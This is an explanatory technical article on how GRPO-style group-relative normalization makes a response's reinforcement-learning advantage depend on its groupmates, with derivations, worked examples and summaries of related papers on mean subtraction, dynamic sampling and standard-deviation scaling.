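# How group-relative normalization makes a response's learning signal depend on the other responses in its group

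## How training on groups of responses works

Group-relative normalization is a step in training large language models with reinforcement learning. A training program samples several responses to one prompt, scores each of them, and compares each score with the others, so a response counts as good or bad relative to the other responses rather than on a fixed scale. The responses sampled for one prompt in one training step form a group of size G, and the other responses in a response's group are its groupmates. The best-known method that uses this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

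Developers apply such methods late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate example answers. In this reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers, and the training program reinforces those that score well. For open-ended requests, developers usually score answers with a reward model, a second network trained on human judgments of which of two answers is better. For mathematics and programming, a checker can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests.

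### From reward to update

Training repeats a loop of four steps:

1. The current model writes G responses to a prompt. It picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ.
2. A checker, reward model or formula gives each response a number, the reward.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage, a signed number that sets how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.
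4. An update to the model's parameters raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

The fourth step rests on a result known as the policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the model in training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update as a product of two factors, which in simplified notation is:

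change in parameters ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The advantage A sets how far to move them in that direction, or in the opposite direction if A is negative.

A short calculation shows why this raises the average reward. The expected reward on a prompt is the sum, over every response the model could write, of π(y | x) times the reward R(y). Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient of that sum is the sum of ∇π(y | x) · R(y). Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, the gradient is the average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over responses drawn from the model. There are too many possible responses to list, but averaging over a few samples gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that the error in any one step has no systematic direction. Williams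 published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

### Why trainers subtract a baseline

The calculation just given uses the raw reward in place of the advantage, which works on average but gives a noisy signal. Suppose a reward model gives one response 10 and another 11. Both rewards are positive, so an update on raw rewards raises the probability of both responses, and the second response's higher reward has a clear effect only after many samples.

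Trainers therefore subtract a baseline b and use R − b as the advantage. With b = 10.5, the update pushes the better response up and the worse one down straight away. Subtracting b changes the noise in the update but not its expected value, because the average of b · ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own responses is b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. This argument requires that b not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts, though b may depend on the prompt.

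One baseline that takes little compute is the running average of all rewards so far in training, but it ignores differences between prompts. On a prompt that the model almost always gets right, a correct answer is expected, yet a baseline averaged over easy and hard prompts would still give it a sizeable positive advantage. A better baseline is the average reward that the current model earns on that particular prompt. When rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this average is the success rate p, the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly. The trainer has to estimate p because its true value is unknown.

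### Groupmates in place of a value model

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on learning from human feedback, makes this estimate with a value model, another network that learns during training to predict, at each token, how much reward the response will go on to earn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for doing without a value model. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it requires much more memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) lists up to four models that PPO must hold in memory at once: the model being trained, a reference copy, the value model and the reward model.

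The alternative is to sample the same prompt several times and let the responses serve as each other's baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) does this in the most direct way. For response i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

The baseline for response i is the mean reward of the other responses in its group. The model samples each response independently, so this mean does not depend on response i. This satisfies the condition above and keeps the estimate exactly unbiased.

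The idea predates its use on language models. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) trained a network to plan short routes through a set of points (the Travelling Salesman Problem) and found that taking several samples per problem let it reach the same performance with less data. The estimator had appeared in earlier work. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) also credits it to Salimans and Knowles (2014), and Kool and his co-authors cite Mnih and Rezende (2016) for the formula in their slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020).

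Ahmadian and colleagues brought RLOO to the fine-tuning of language models and argued that these models have little need for PPO's protections against erratic updates. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are far less erratic than those of a network that starts from random parameters. In one experiment, the more PPO relied on its value model's predictions, the lower the reward it reached. A plain policy gradient beat PPO in win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the model and dataset, and RLOO did better than PPO throughout. Those tests used dialogue and summarization data scored by reward models, so they are weaker evidence about long mathematical reasoning.

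Dropping the value model means generating more responses per prompt, which takes time. It also makes the training signal coarser. Lambert notes that methods without a value model give every token in a response the same advantage, whereas PPO can give each token its own. If a solution contains a wrong step but still ends correctly, training reinforces that step as much as the steps that corrected it.

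GRPO also uses the group, but in two operations. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The first operation, subtracting the full group mean, is almost the same as RLOO. It gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, a constant that a slightly larger step size makes up for. The second operation, dividing by the standard deviation, has no counterpart in RLOO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") that leaves out this division.

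The advantage then enters an objective that GRPO takes over, with changes, from PPO:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρ Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β · KL }

The sums run over the responses i in the group and the tokens t in each response. |yᵢ| is the length of response i, and dividing by it also affects how long responses become during training. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping stops the advantage from pushing a token's probability further once ρ has moved more than ε away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. The KL penalty, with strength β, discourages the model's probabilities from drifting away from those of a reference copy of itself.

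Clipping and the KL penalty matter less in many later runs. Immediately after sampling, ρ equals 1, so clipping has no effect. Liu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker removes this concern. In the formula above, the groupmates' rewards affect a response's learning signal only through Aᵢ.

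In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses to each and scoring them with a reward model. The model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH set. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without example solutions to imitate. Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and the reward added a score for the correct answer to a score for the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That gain reflects the whole training setup, including a strong base model and very long answers, so it does not show how much the group-based advantage contributed. The result made GRPO the usual starting point. *Reinforcement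 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey since updated, describes Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Magistral as models trained with GRPO or methods built on it, in some cases with a changed advantage formula.

### One correct answer in two groups of eight

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question G times, and a checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If k of the answers are correct, the mean reward is k/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G. Under the GRPO formula, the advantage of a correct answer is then √((G − k)/k).

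If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or 2.65, and each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38. If seven answers are correct, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is again 0.33, so each correct answer gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The same correct answer would earn a reward of 1 in either group, but its advantage would be seven times as large in the first.

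| Correct answers out of eight | Reward of a correct answer | Its GRPO advantage | Its advantage without the division | Its RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.65 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a unanimous group, in which all responses receive the same outcome. The correct answers provide no learning signal because there is no difference between outcomes to compare. The same is true of a group of eight wrong answers.

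Subtracting the mean produces the sevenfold gap between the first and third rows. It gives advantages of 0.875 and 0.125, and dividing by the standard deviation leaves their ratio unchanged because the two groups have the same standard deviation. Dividing does change how lopsided groups compare with evenly split ones. A lone correct answer gets 1.75 times the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly split group if the trainer only subtracts the mean, and 2.65 times if the trainer also divides.

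Part of this dependence is useful. A group with one correct answer usually comes from a hard question, where success is rare and worth reinforcing, while a group with seven usually comes from an easy one. But groups also differ by luck. Suppose the model's true success rate on a question is one half. The same correct answer from the same model then gets a GRPO advantage of 1.00 or 0.77 about 55% of the time, when three or four of its groupmates are correct. It gets 0.38 about 5% of the time, when six are correct, and 2.65 in one case out of 128, when none are.

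Subtracting the mean reward of the other responses in the group makes a response's signal depend partly on luck, but the argument that baselines are harmless still applies because that mean does not depend on the response being adjusted. The argument does not extend to division, which scales the whole signal from a prompt by a factor that varies from group to group and depends partly on the response's own reward.

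In all of these cases, the checker would give the answer a 1 regardless of the other responses in the group. Only the learning signal depends on the group. The average reward, which training is meant to raise, is defined without reference to the other responses. Some training schemes make the reward itself depend on the group, for instance by having a judge rank the responses and rewarding each according to its rank. One can tell the two situations apart by keeping a response fixed, replacing the rest of its group, and checking whether its reward changes, before any baseline subtraction or division. If it does, the response no longer has a score of its own, and its average reward depends on how good the model's other responses have become.

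## Mathematical analyses of subtracting the group mean

When a trainer only subtracts the group mean from the rewards, a response's advantage in a given step depends partly on which other responses happened to be sampled, but the expected update is correct up to a constant factor. The proof is short, but it requires four conditions that some training systems violate.

### Why the groupmates' rewards cancel

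Let sᵢ = ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), the direction that makes response i more likely, and let bᵢ be the mean reward of its groupmates. RLOO's update on one prompt is the average of (rᵢ − bᵢ)sᵢ over the group. For any fixed set of groupmates, bᵢ is constant, so bᵢsᵢ averages to zero over possible responses yᵢ, as it does for any baseline independent of the response. It therefore also averages to zero when the groupmates vary. The expected update is then the expected value of rᵢsᵢ, which is the gradient of the expected reward.

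GRPO's mean also includes the response's own reward. Bay and Yearick derive the resulting factor of (G − 1)/G from the fact that the group's rewards add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ:

rᵢ − mean = rᵢ − [rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ] / G = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, 7/8 in groups of eight and 63/64 in groups of 64. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the estimator as technically biased but harmless in practice, while *ViRA* (2026) counts both versions as unbiased. The two papers use different terms but agree mathematically that the expected update has the right direction.

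A higher learning rate makes up for the factor only if all groups have the same size. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the factor for multi-turn programming tasks, where a group consists of the responses at one turn. If these groups vary in size, their updates shrink by different proportions, such as half for a group of two and a sixteenth for a group of 16. The leave-one-out baseline removes the factor.

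The cancellation concerns the average, whereas each training step uses one particular group per prompt. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the remaining noise by showing that the GRPO gradient is a U-statistic, a kind of estimator that averages a function over all pairs (or larger subsets) of a sample. For mean subtraction the pairs are easy to write down. RLOO's update equals the average, over all pairs of responses i and j in the group, of

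½ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)

A pair of responses with different rewards moves the model toward the better response and away from the worse one, and a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. A standard decomposition of U-statistics splits the update into two parts. The first is the update the trainer would compute with the prompt's true expected reward as the baseline, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the group size. The second comes from estimating that baseline from groupmates and shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/G. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GRPO asymptotically matches an "oracle" algorithm that knows the true value function, but in a group of eight the second part can still be noticeable.

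### Four conditions and what breaks them

The model has to sample each response independently of the others. *Le Critique* gives a sufficient condition for each token, which is that the information in the baseline is independent of that token, given the text before it. Systems that save computation by branching several responses from a common opening violate this condition, because the other responses' rewards then depend on tokens in that opening. If all G responses share the opening and the loss weights them equally, the opening receives no learning signal, because the responses' advantages sum to zero.

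When each reward depends only on the response being scored, the mean reward of the other responses in the group is independent of that response. If a judge ranks the group instead, a strong response lowers the other responses' rewards, so their mean depends on it.

The proof applies only to subtracting the group mean. Dividing by the group's standard deviation invalidates it because the response's own reward affects the divisor. Clipping can also invalidate it in later updates on the same responses.

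**No selection of groups.** Choosing which groups to use after seeing their rewards can change the expected update. Choosing prompts in advance, based on their past results, is milder because it changes how often each prompt is used but not the direction of its expected update. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves that every such sampling rule amounts to training on its own objective.

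*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) draws more responses for prompts with a low success rate p. When the number of draws was proportional to 1/p, hard prompts came to dominate the sampling budget and the average reward in the batch eventually fell. A milder rule, which weighted both the sampling and the gradient by 1/√p, avoided this.

### Unanimous groups and dynamic sampling

The most common form of selection removes unanimous groups. With right-or-wrong rewards, all G responses are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a unanimous group is

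p^G + (1 − p)^G

These groups, which provide no learning signal, are common when p is close to 0 or 1:

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Drawing groups directly from the logged answers gave nearly the same figure. Okonkwo and colleagues put the share at about half of a uniformly sampled batch and note that it grows as the model improves.

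DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a GRPO variant that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces these groups through dynamic sampling. The trainer samples more prompts than it needs, generates G responses to each, and discards every prompt whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. It keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives the usual reason for this, which is that prompts without a gradient weaken the batch's signal and make it noisier.

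The drawback, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) emphasises, is that the trainer must generate responses in full before it can identify and discard the useless ones. Okonkwo and colleagues compared dynamic sampling with plain GRPO in runs of 300 updates with groups of eight. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling generated 2.94 times as many responses and raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.8% to 36.5%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it generated 2.41 times as many and raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.7%. These comparisons hold the number of updates fixed, but not the amount of computation. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) found no gain for its 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose average accuracy was 70.6% with filtering and resampling and 71.2% without.

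In theory, dynamic sampling should affect the noise in the average update but not its direction. A unanimous group contributes zero, so removing it leaves the sum unchanged. Replacing it with a mixed group, which contains both correct and wrong answers, multiplies the average update by one over the overall share of mixed groups, or about 1.8 when 44% of groups are unanimous. This factor is the same for every prompt, and Okonkwo and colleagues prove that the objective stays the same apart from this rescaling.

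It matters that the trainer replaces a discarded prompt with a new one. If it instead resampled the same prompt until a mixed group appeared, each prompt would get its own factor, which would be 1.01 at p = 0.5, 1.76 at p = 0.1 and about 13 at p = 0.01. It also matters that the discarded groups have zero advantages. If the reward includes a shaping term, a group's responses can be all correct or all incorrect and still have unequal rewards, and discarding that group then changes the objective.

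Some methods keep unanimous groups and give them a learning signal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, assigns them an artificial advantage. This changes the expected update, and the paper proves an upper bound on the resulting bias relative to GRPO.

### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the proof above. They compare a response's group-relative advantage, rᵢ minus the group mean, with its advantage against the true success rate, rᵢ − p. Considering only mixed groups, they find that the group-relative advantage is too low on average when p is below one half and too high when p is above it. They argue that the model learns too little from rare correct answers to hard prompts and receives too small a penalty for rare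 wrong answers to easy ones.

Take p = 0.1 and G = 8. About 43% of groups are unanimous, nearly all of them all wrong. Leaving those out raises the expected group mean to

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) ≈ 0.176

The baseline in the remaining groups is therefore too high by 0.076 on average. When p is below 1/G, the baseline is always too high, because a mixed group contains at least one correct answer and so has a mean of at least 1/G. Yang and colleagues calculate that, for groups of up to eight responses and success rates distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.25, the advantage estimate is too low in more than 78% of cases.

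Their formulas also give the average advantage of correct and wrong answers separately:

| p = 0.1, G = 8 | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage against the true success rate | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| Average advantage, all groups | 0.788 | −0.088 |
| Average advantage, mixed groups only | 0.788 | −0.168 |
| Share of responses, all groups | 10% | 90% |
| Share of responses, mixed groups only | 17.6% | 82.4% |

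Correct answers get less than 0.9 on average only because the mean includes the response's own reward, which scales the expected advantage by 7/8. This factor is the same for easy and hard prompts. Restricting attention to mixed groups mainly affects wrong answers, because at this success rate a group containing a correct answer is almost never all correct. About 48% of wrong answers fall in all-wrong groups and get an advantage of zero, while the rest get −0.168 on average. The average over all wrong answers is −0.088, which is 7/8 of the true value.

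The larger penalties in mixed groups therefore exactly offset the missing penalties in unanimous ones. Yang and colleagues state in their proof that the expected error is zero without the restriction to mixed groups, and remark that the restriction does not affect training. Their theorem is correct, but it applies only to mixed groups. It does not show that the total update favours easy prompts over hard ones, because with mean subtraction alone the total is 7/8 of the true gradient at every success rate.

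Their empirical check has a similar limitation. They picked prompts on which the model Qwen3-4B-Base had given exactly one correct answer in eight, 50 from each of two datasets, and sampled 128 responses to each. The true success rate appeared to be below one in eight for 24 prompts in one dataset and 15 in the other, so for most of the prompts the group mean had apparently not been too high. The theorem fixes a prompt and averages over its possible groups. A trainer who sees one correct answer in a group must instead infer the prompt's success rate from that group, and this inference depends on the mix of prompts in the dataset.

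The same distinction settles a disagreement about dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that this multiplies the average advantage of correct answers by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of wrong answers by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). With a success rate of p = 0.1 and a group size of G = 8, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92. They infer that dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid wrong answers to hard prompts more than to repeat correct ones. But discarding groups also multiplies the share of correct answers by 1.76 and the share of wrong answers by 0.92. Multiplying the two factors for each kind of answer gives 1.76 in both cases, so the asymmetry disappears from the total, as Okonkwo and colleagues' result implies.

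### Reweighting by difficulty

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall success rate, which it updates from the accuracy of each batch. It then compares C with the success rate p̂ of the current group and multiplies each advantage by

λ · exp(± |p̂ − C|)

The sign is positive for a correct answer in a group that did worse than C and for a wrong answer in a group that did better, which are the surprising outcomes. It is negative for the unsurprising outcomes. With C = 0.5 and λ = 1.3, a lone correct answer in a group of eight has its advantage multiplied by 1.89, and the seven wrong answers have theirs multiplied by 0.89. If only one of the eight answers is wrong, its factor is 1.89 and the factor for the correct answers is 0.89.

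The method improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks in all nine combinations of model and algorithm. GSPO, one of the algorithms, is a GRPO variant that computes the probability ratio ρ for whole responses instead of single tokens.

| Model | GRPO, without → with HA-DW | GSPO, without → with | DAPO, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 → 48.7 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 49.5 |
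| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 → 52.5 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 50.7 → 53.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 → 27.1 | 24.9 → 25.8 | 26.5 → 28.1 |

Several checks support the gain from HA-DW. Over five independent runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, adding it to GRPO improved scores by 1.4 to 3.2 points depending on the benchmark, and each difference was statistically significant. Doubling the group size to 16 without HA-DW gave an average of only 47.0. When training was fixed at 120 million generated tokens, the model scored 48.0 with HA-DW and 46.5 without it.

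Other results make the gain harder to interpret. Replacing the running estimate C with a constant 0.5 gave an average accuracy of 47.8, which preserves more than half of the gain. The constant λ multiplies every advantage equally, and the AdamW optimizer used here largely cancels this rescaling, yet average accuracy varied from 46.5 at λ = 0.5 to 48.7 at λ = 1.3. The headline figure of 48.7 is the best of seven settings of λ on the same five benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

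A further calculation shows what reweighting of this kind can do. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average of s over the model's correct answers, weighted by their probability, is ∇p, and over its wrong answers it is −∇p. If a rule sets advantages from the group's rewards alone, its expected update on a prompt is therefore

(average advantage of a correct answer − average advantage of a wrong answer) · ∇p

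where the averages run over all groups. Leaving aside clipping and division by length, such a rule can change how much a prompt counts but not the direction in which it moves the model. Under mean subtraction with G = 8, the bracket is 0.875 for every prompt. Adding HA-DW with C = 0.5 makes a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 count about 28% more relative to one at 0.5. A prompt at 0.9 gains just as much, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as restraining learning on easy prompts.

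HA-DW is thus better understood as giving extreme prompts more weight than as removing an error from the total update. Gan and colleagues' remedy similarly doubles the advantage of correct answers whenever fewer than half of the group's answers are correct. At p = 0.1, correct answers supply 90% of the expected update under mean subtraction, so doubling their advantages nearly doubles the prompt's weight. In their tests on two Qwen3 models, this raised average accuracy by about 5% over the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. Both sets of gains suggest that extra weight on hard prompts can help, even though mean subtraction does not underweight those prompts.

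## Mathematical analyses of dividing by the group's standard deviation

With mean subtraction alone, an extra percentage point of success counts the same in the expected update on a hard prompt as on an easy one. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 more weight relative to prompts near one half, but doesn't change the average direction of the update on each prompt. When rewards take many values, the division can also change which responses training reinforces. Some researchers consider the extra weight a bias and remove it, while others defend it as a sensible step size for each prompt.

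### The update from one group

Suppose k of the G responses to a prompt are correct, with at least one correct and one wrong. The standard deviation of the rewards is then σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and the GRPO advantage is (G − k)/(Gσ) for each correct response and −k/(Gσ) for each wrong one.

Write s̄₊ for the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the correct responses in the group and s̄₋ for the average over the wrong ones. The update is the average over the group of each response's advantage times its direction:

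(1/G) · [k · (G − k)/(Gσ) · s̄₊ − (G − k) · k/(Gσ) · s̄₋] = k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², this simplifies to

σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Bay and Yearick call this result the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ is the contrast between correct and incorrect responses. It directs the update toward making the group's correct responses more likely and its incorrect ones less likely, and σ scales the update. Without division by σ, the update is σ² times the same contrast. The identity is exact for any model and group size, but it leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and division by response length.

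A common misreading is that GRPO makes its largest updates on lopsided groups. The advantage of 2.65 for a lone correct answer in a group of eight invites it, but the other seven responses have only −0.38. In an evenly split group, all eight have an advantage of 1.00 or −1.00. If the contrast is equally long in both groups, the evenly split one gets the larger update:

| Correct answers out of eight | σ | Update relative to an even split, with division | Without division |
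|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The division therefore narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups without reversing it.

In practice, contrasts differ in length. With one correct answer, s̄₊ is the direction of a single response, with all its peculiarities, whereas averaging over four responses cancels some of them. In the extreme case where the eight directions are equally long and at right angles to one another, the contrast in a group with one correct answer is 1.51 times as long as in an evenly split group, which exactly offsets the factor of 0.66. Every mixed group would then produce an update of the same length with the division, but without it the update from the group with one correct answer would be 0.66 times as long as the one from the evenly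 split group.

Bay and Yearick applied the identity to a realistic mix of prompts, the Big-Math problems, using solve rates from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. Assuming equal contrasts and very large groups, they found that dividing by the standard deviation increased the contribution of problems with a solve rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 13.9% to 24.7% of the total update. The contribution of problems with a solve rate between 0.4 and 0.6 fell from 22.8% to 17.5%.

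They also simulated 150 training steps on 6,000 prompts, with groups of eight and starting success rates taken from the same data. The extreme prompts supplied 14.3% of the update without the division and 17.0% with it. This shift is much smaller than the large-group figures suggest, because the eight responses to an extreme prompt so often all succeed or all fail, which leaves them with no learning signal. Even so, the quarter of prompts with the lowest starting success rates reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

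The simulation is weak evidence about language models because each prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one prompt could not affect another. Step size may also explain part of the difference on hard prompts. Since σ never exceeds one half, dividing by it at least doubles every update at a given learning rate.

### The objective that the division implies

The identity describes one group. To find out what training aims at over many groups, one has to average it. Within a prompt's mixed groups, the average of s̄₊ is ∇p/p and the average of s̄₋ is −∇p/(1 − p), whatever the number of correct answers. The contrast therefore averages ∇p/(p(1 − p)), and the expected update is

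(average of σ over groups) / (p(1 − p)) · ∇p

The factor in front of ∇p is the prompt's weight. Without the division, the average of σ² replaces the average of σ. It equals p(1 − p) · (G − 1)/G, so p cancels and all prompts again count equally. With the division, p does not cancel. In a very large group σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), and the weight becomes

1/√(p(1 − p))

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, splits this weight into the parts that come from correct and wrong answers. In large groups, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)), and the weight is the difference between them. As in groups of eight, the rarer outcome gets the advantage with the larger magnitude.

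An update of ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). With large groups, GRPO therefore raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average success rate. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives this as a special case of a general rule that converts advantage formulas into objectives. Davis and Recht (2025) reached the same result independently in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* They show that several training methods each maximize some increasing function of p, which is p itself for plain REINFORCE.

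Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt every time. They value partial progress differently, which affects the course of training and where it ends if the model cannot solve everything. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on one prompt from 5% to 6% and lower it on another from 50% to 48%. The average success rate falls by half a percentage point, but the average of 2·arcsin(√p) rises because the curve is 2.3 times as steep at 5% as at 50%. Liu and colleagues call this GRPO's "question-level difficulty bias", and it is one of their reasons for leaving the division out of Dr. GRPO.

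Statisticians have long used the arcsine function as a variance-stabilizing transform. An estimate of p from a fixed number of samples varies most when p is near one half, but the arcsine of the estimate's square root has roughly the same variance at every p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note the connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable.

### Why group size matters

The arcsine formula describes very large groups and exaggerates the effect in groups of the usual size. The exact formula, with the average of σ in it, gives the following weights relative to a prompt with a success rate of 0.5:

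| Success rate p | G = 2 or 3 | G = 8 | G = 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.39 | 5.03 |

In groups of two or three, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so the division only changes the overall step size. In groups of eight, no prompt can count more than about 1.43 times as much as one with a 50% success rate. The update in the example above, which gains one point at 5% and loses two at 50%, would lower the objective that GRPO follows with groups of eight but raise it with groups of 64. Enlarging the groups to reduce noise therefore also strengthens the difficulty weighting, unless the trainer omits the division.

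Bay and Yearick express the same dependence as a rule for choosing group size. A prompt needs roughly 1/(8εp(1 − p)) responses to come within a fraction ε of the large-group gradient. By the exact calculation, reaching 95% of that gradient takes 11 responses at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05. With eight responses, a prompt at p = 0.05 reaches 54% of the large-group gradient. Falling short of the large-group limit does no harm if the aim is to raise the plain success rate, because the difficulty weighting is strongest at that limit.

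The weighting is also symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time counts as much as one that it solves 5% of the time. Developers who want to emphasize only hard prompts need a different rule. In a method from Thrampoulidis and colleagues, developers choose an increasing function F(p) to maximize and multiply each GRPO advantage by F′(p̂) · √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group. Multiplying by 1 − p̂, for example, gives prompts a weight of √((1 − p)/p) in large groups, which rises as prompts get harder and falls to zero for prompts the model always solves. The corresponding objective is arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the developers of Kimi 1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, did nearly the same thing by sampling prompts in proportion to 1 − p̂.

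### Interaction with the KL penalty

In runs with a KL penalty, the division also changes how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its reference copy, because it scales the reward part of the update but not the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in large groups this is equivalent to multiplying the penalty's strength β by the standard deviation of the rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is at most one half, so the division at least halves the effective penalty. The penalty weakens further as the model's answers to a prompt become more uniformly right or wrong.

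Mroueh calculates where the success rate settles under this arrangement. He assumes that each round of training finds the best possible model given the advantages from the previous round and the KL penalty. Leaving out a small constant that he adds to the variance, the success rate p in one round leads to the following rate in the next:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−1/(β√(p(1 − p)))))

Here p_ref is the reference copy's success rate. Mroueh proves that the fixed point lies above p_ref, so training improves on the reference. Without the division, the exponent would be −1/β. With p_ref = 0.1 and β = 1, the success rate would settle at 0.45 with the division and 0.23 without it. A penalty of β = 1 is unusually strong. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as a software default, the success rate approaches 1 in both cases.

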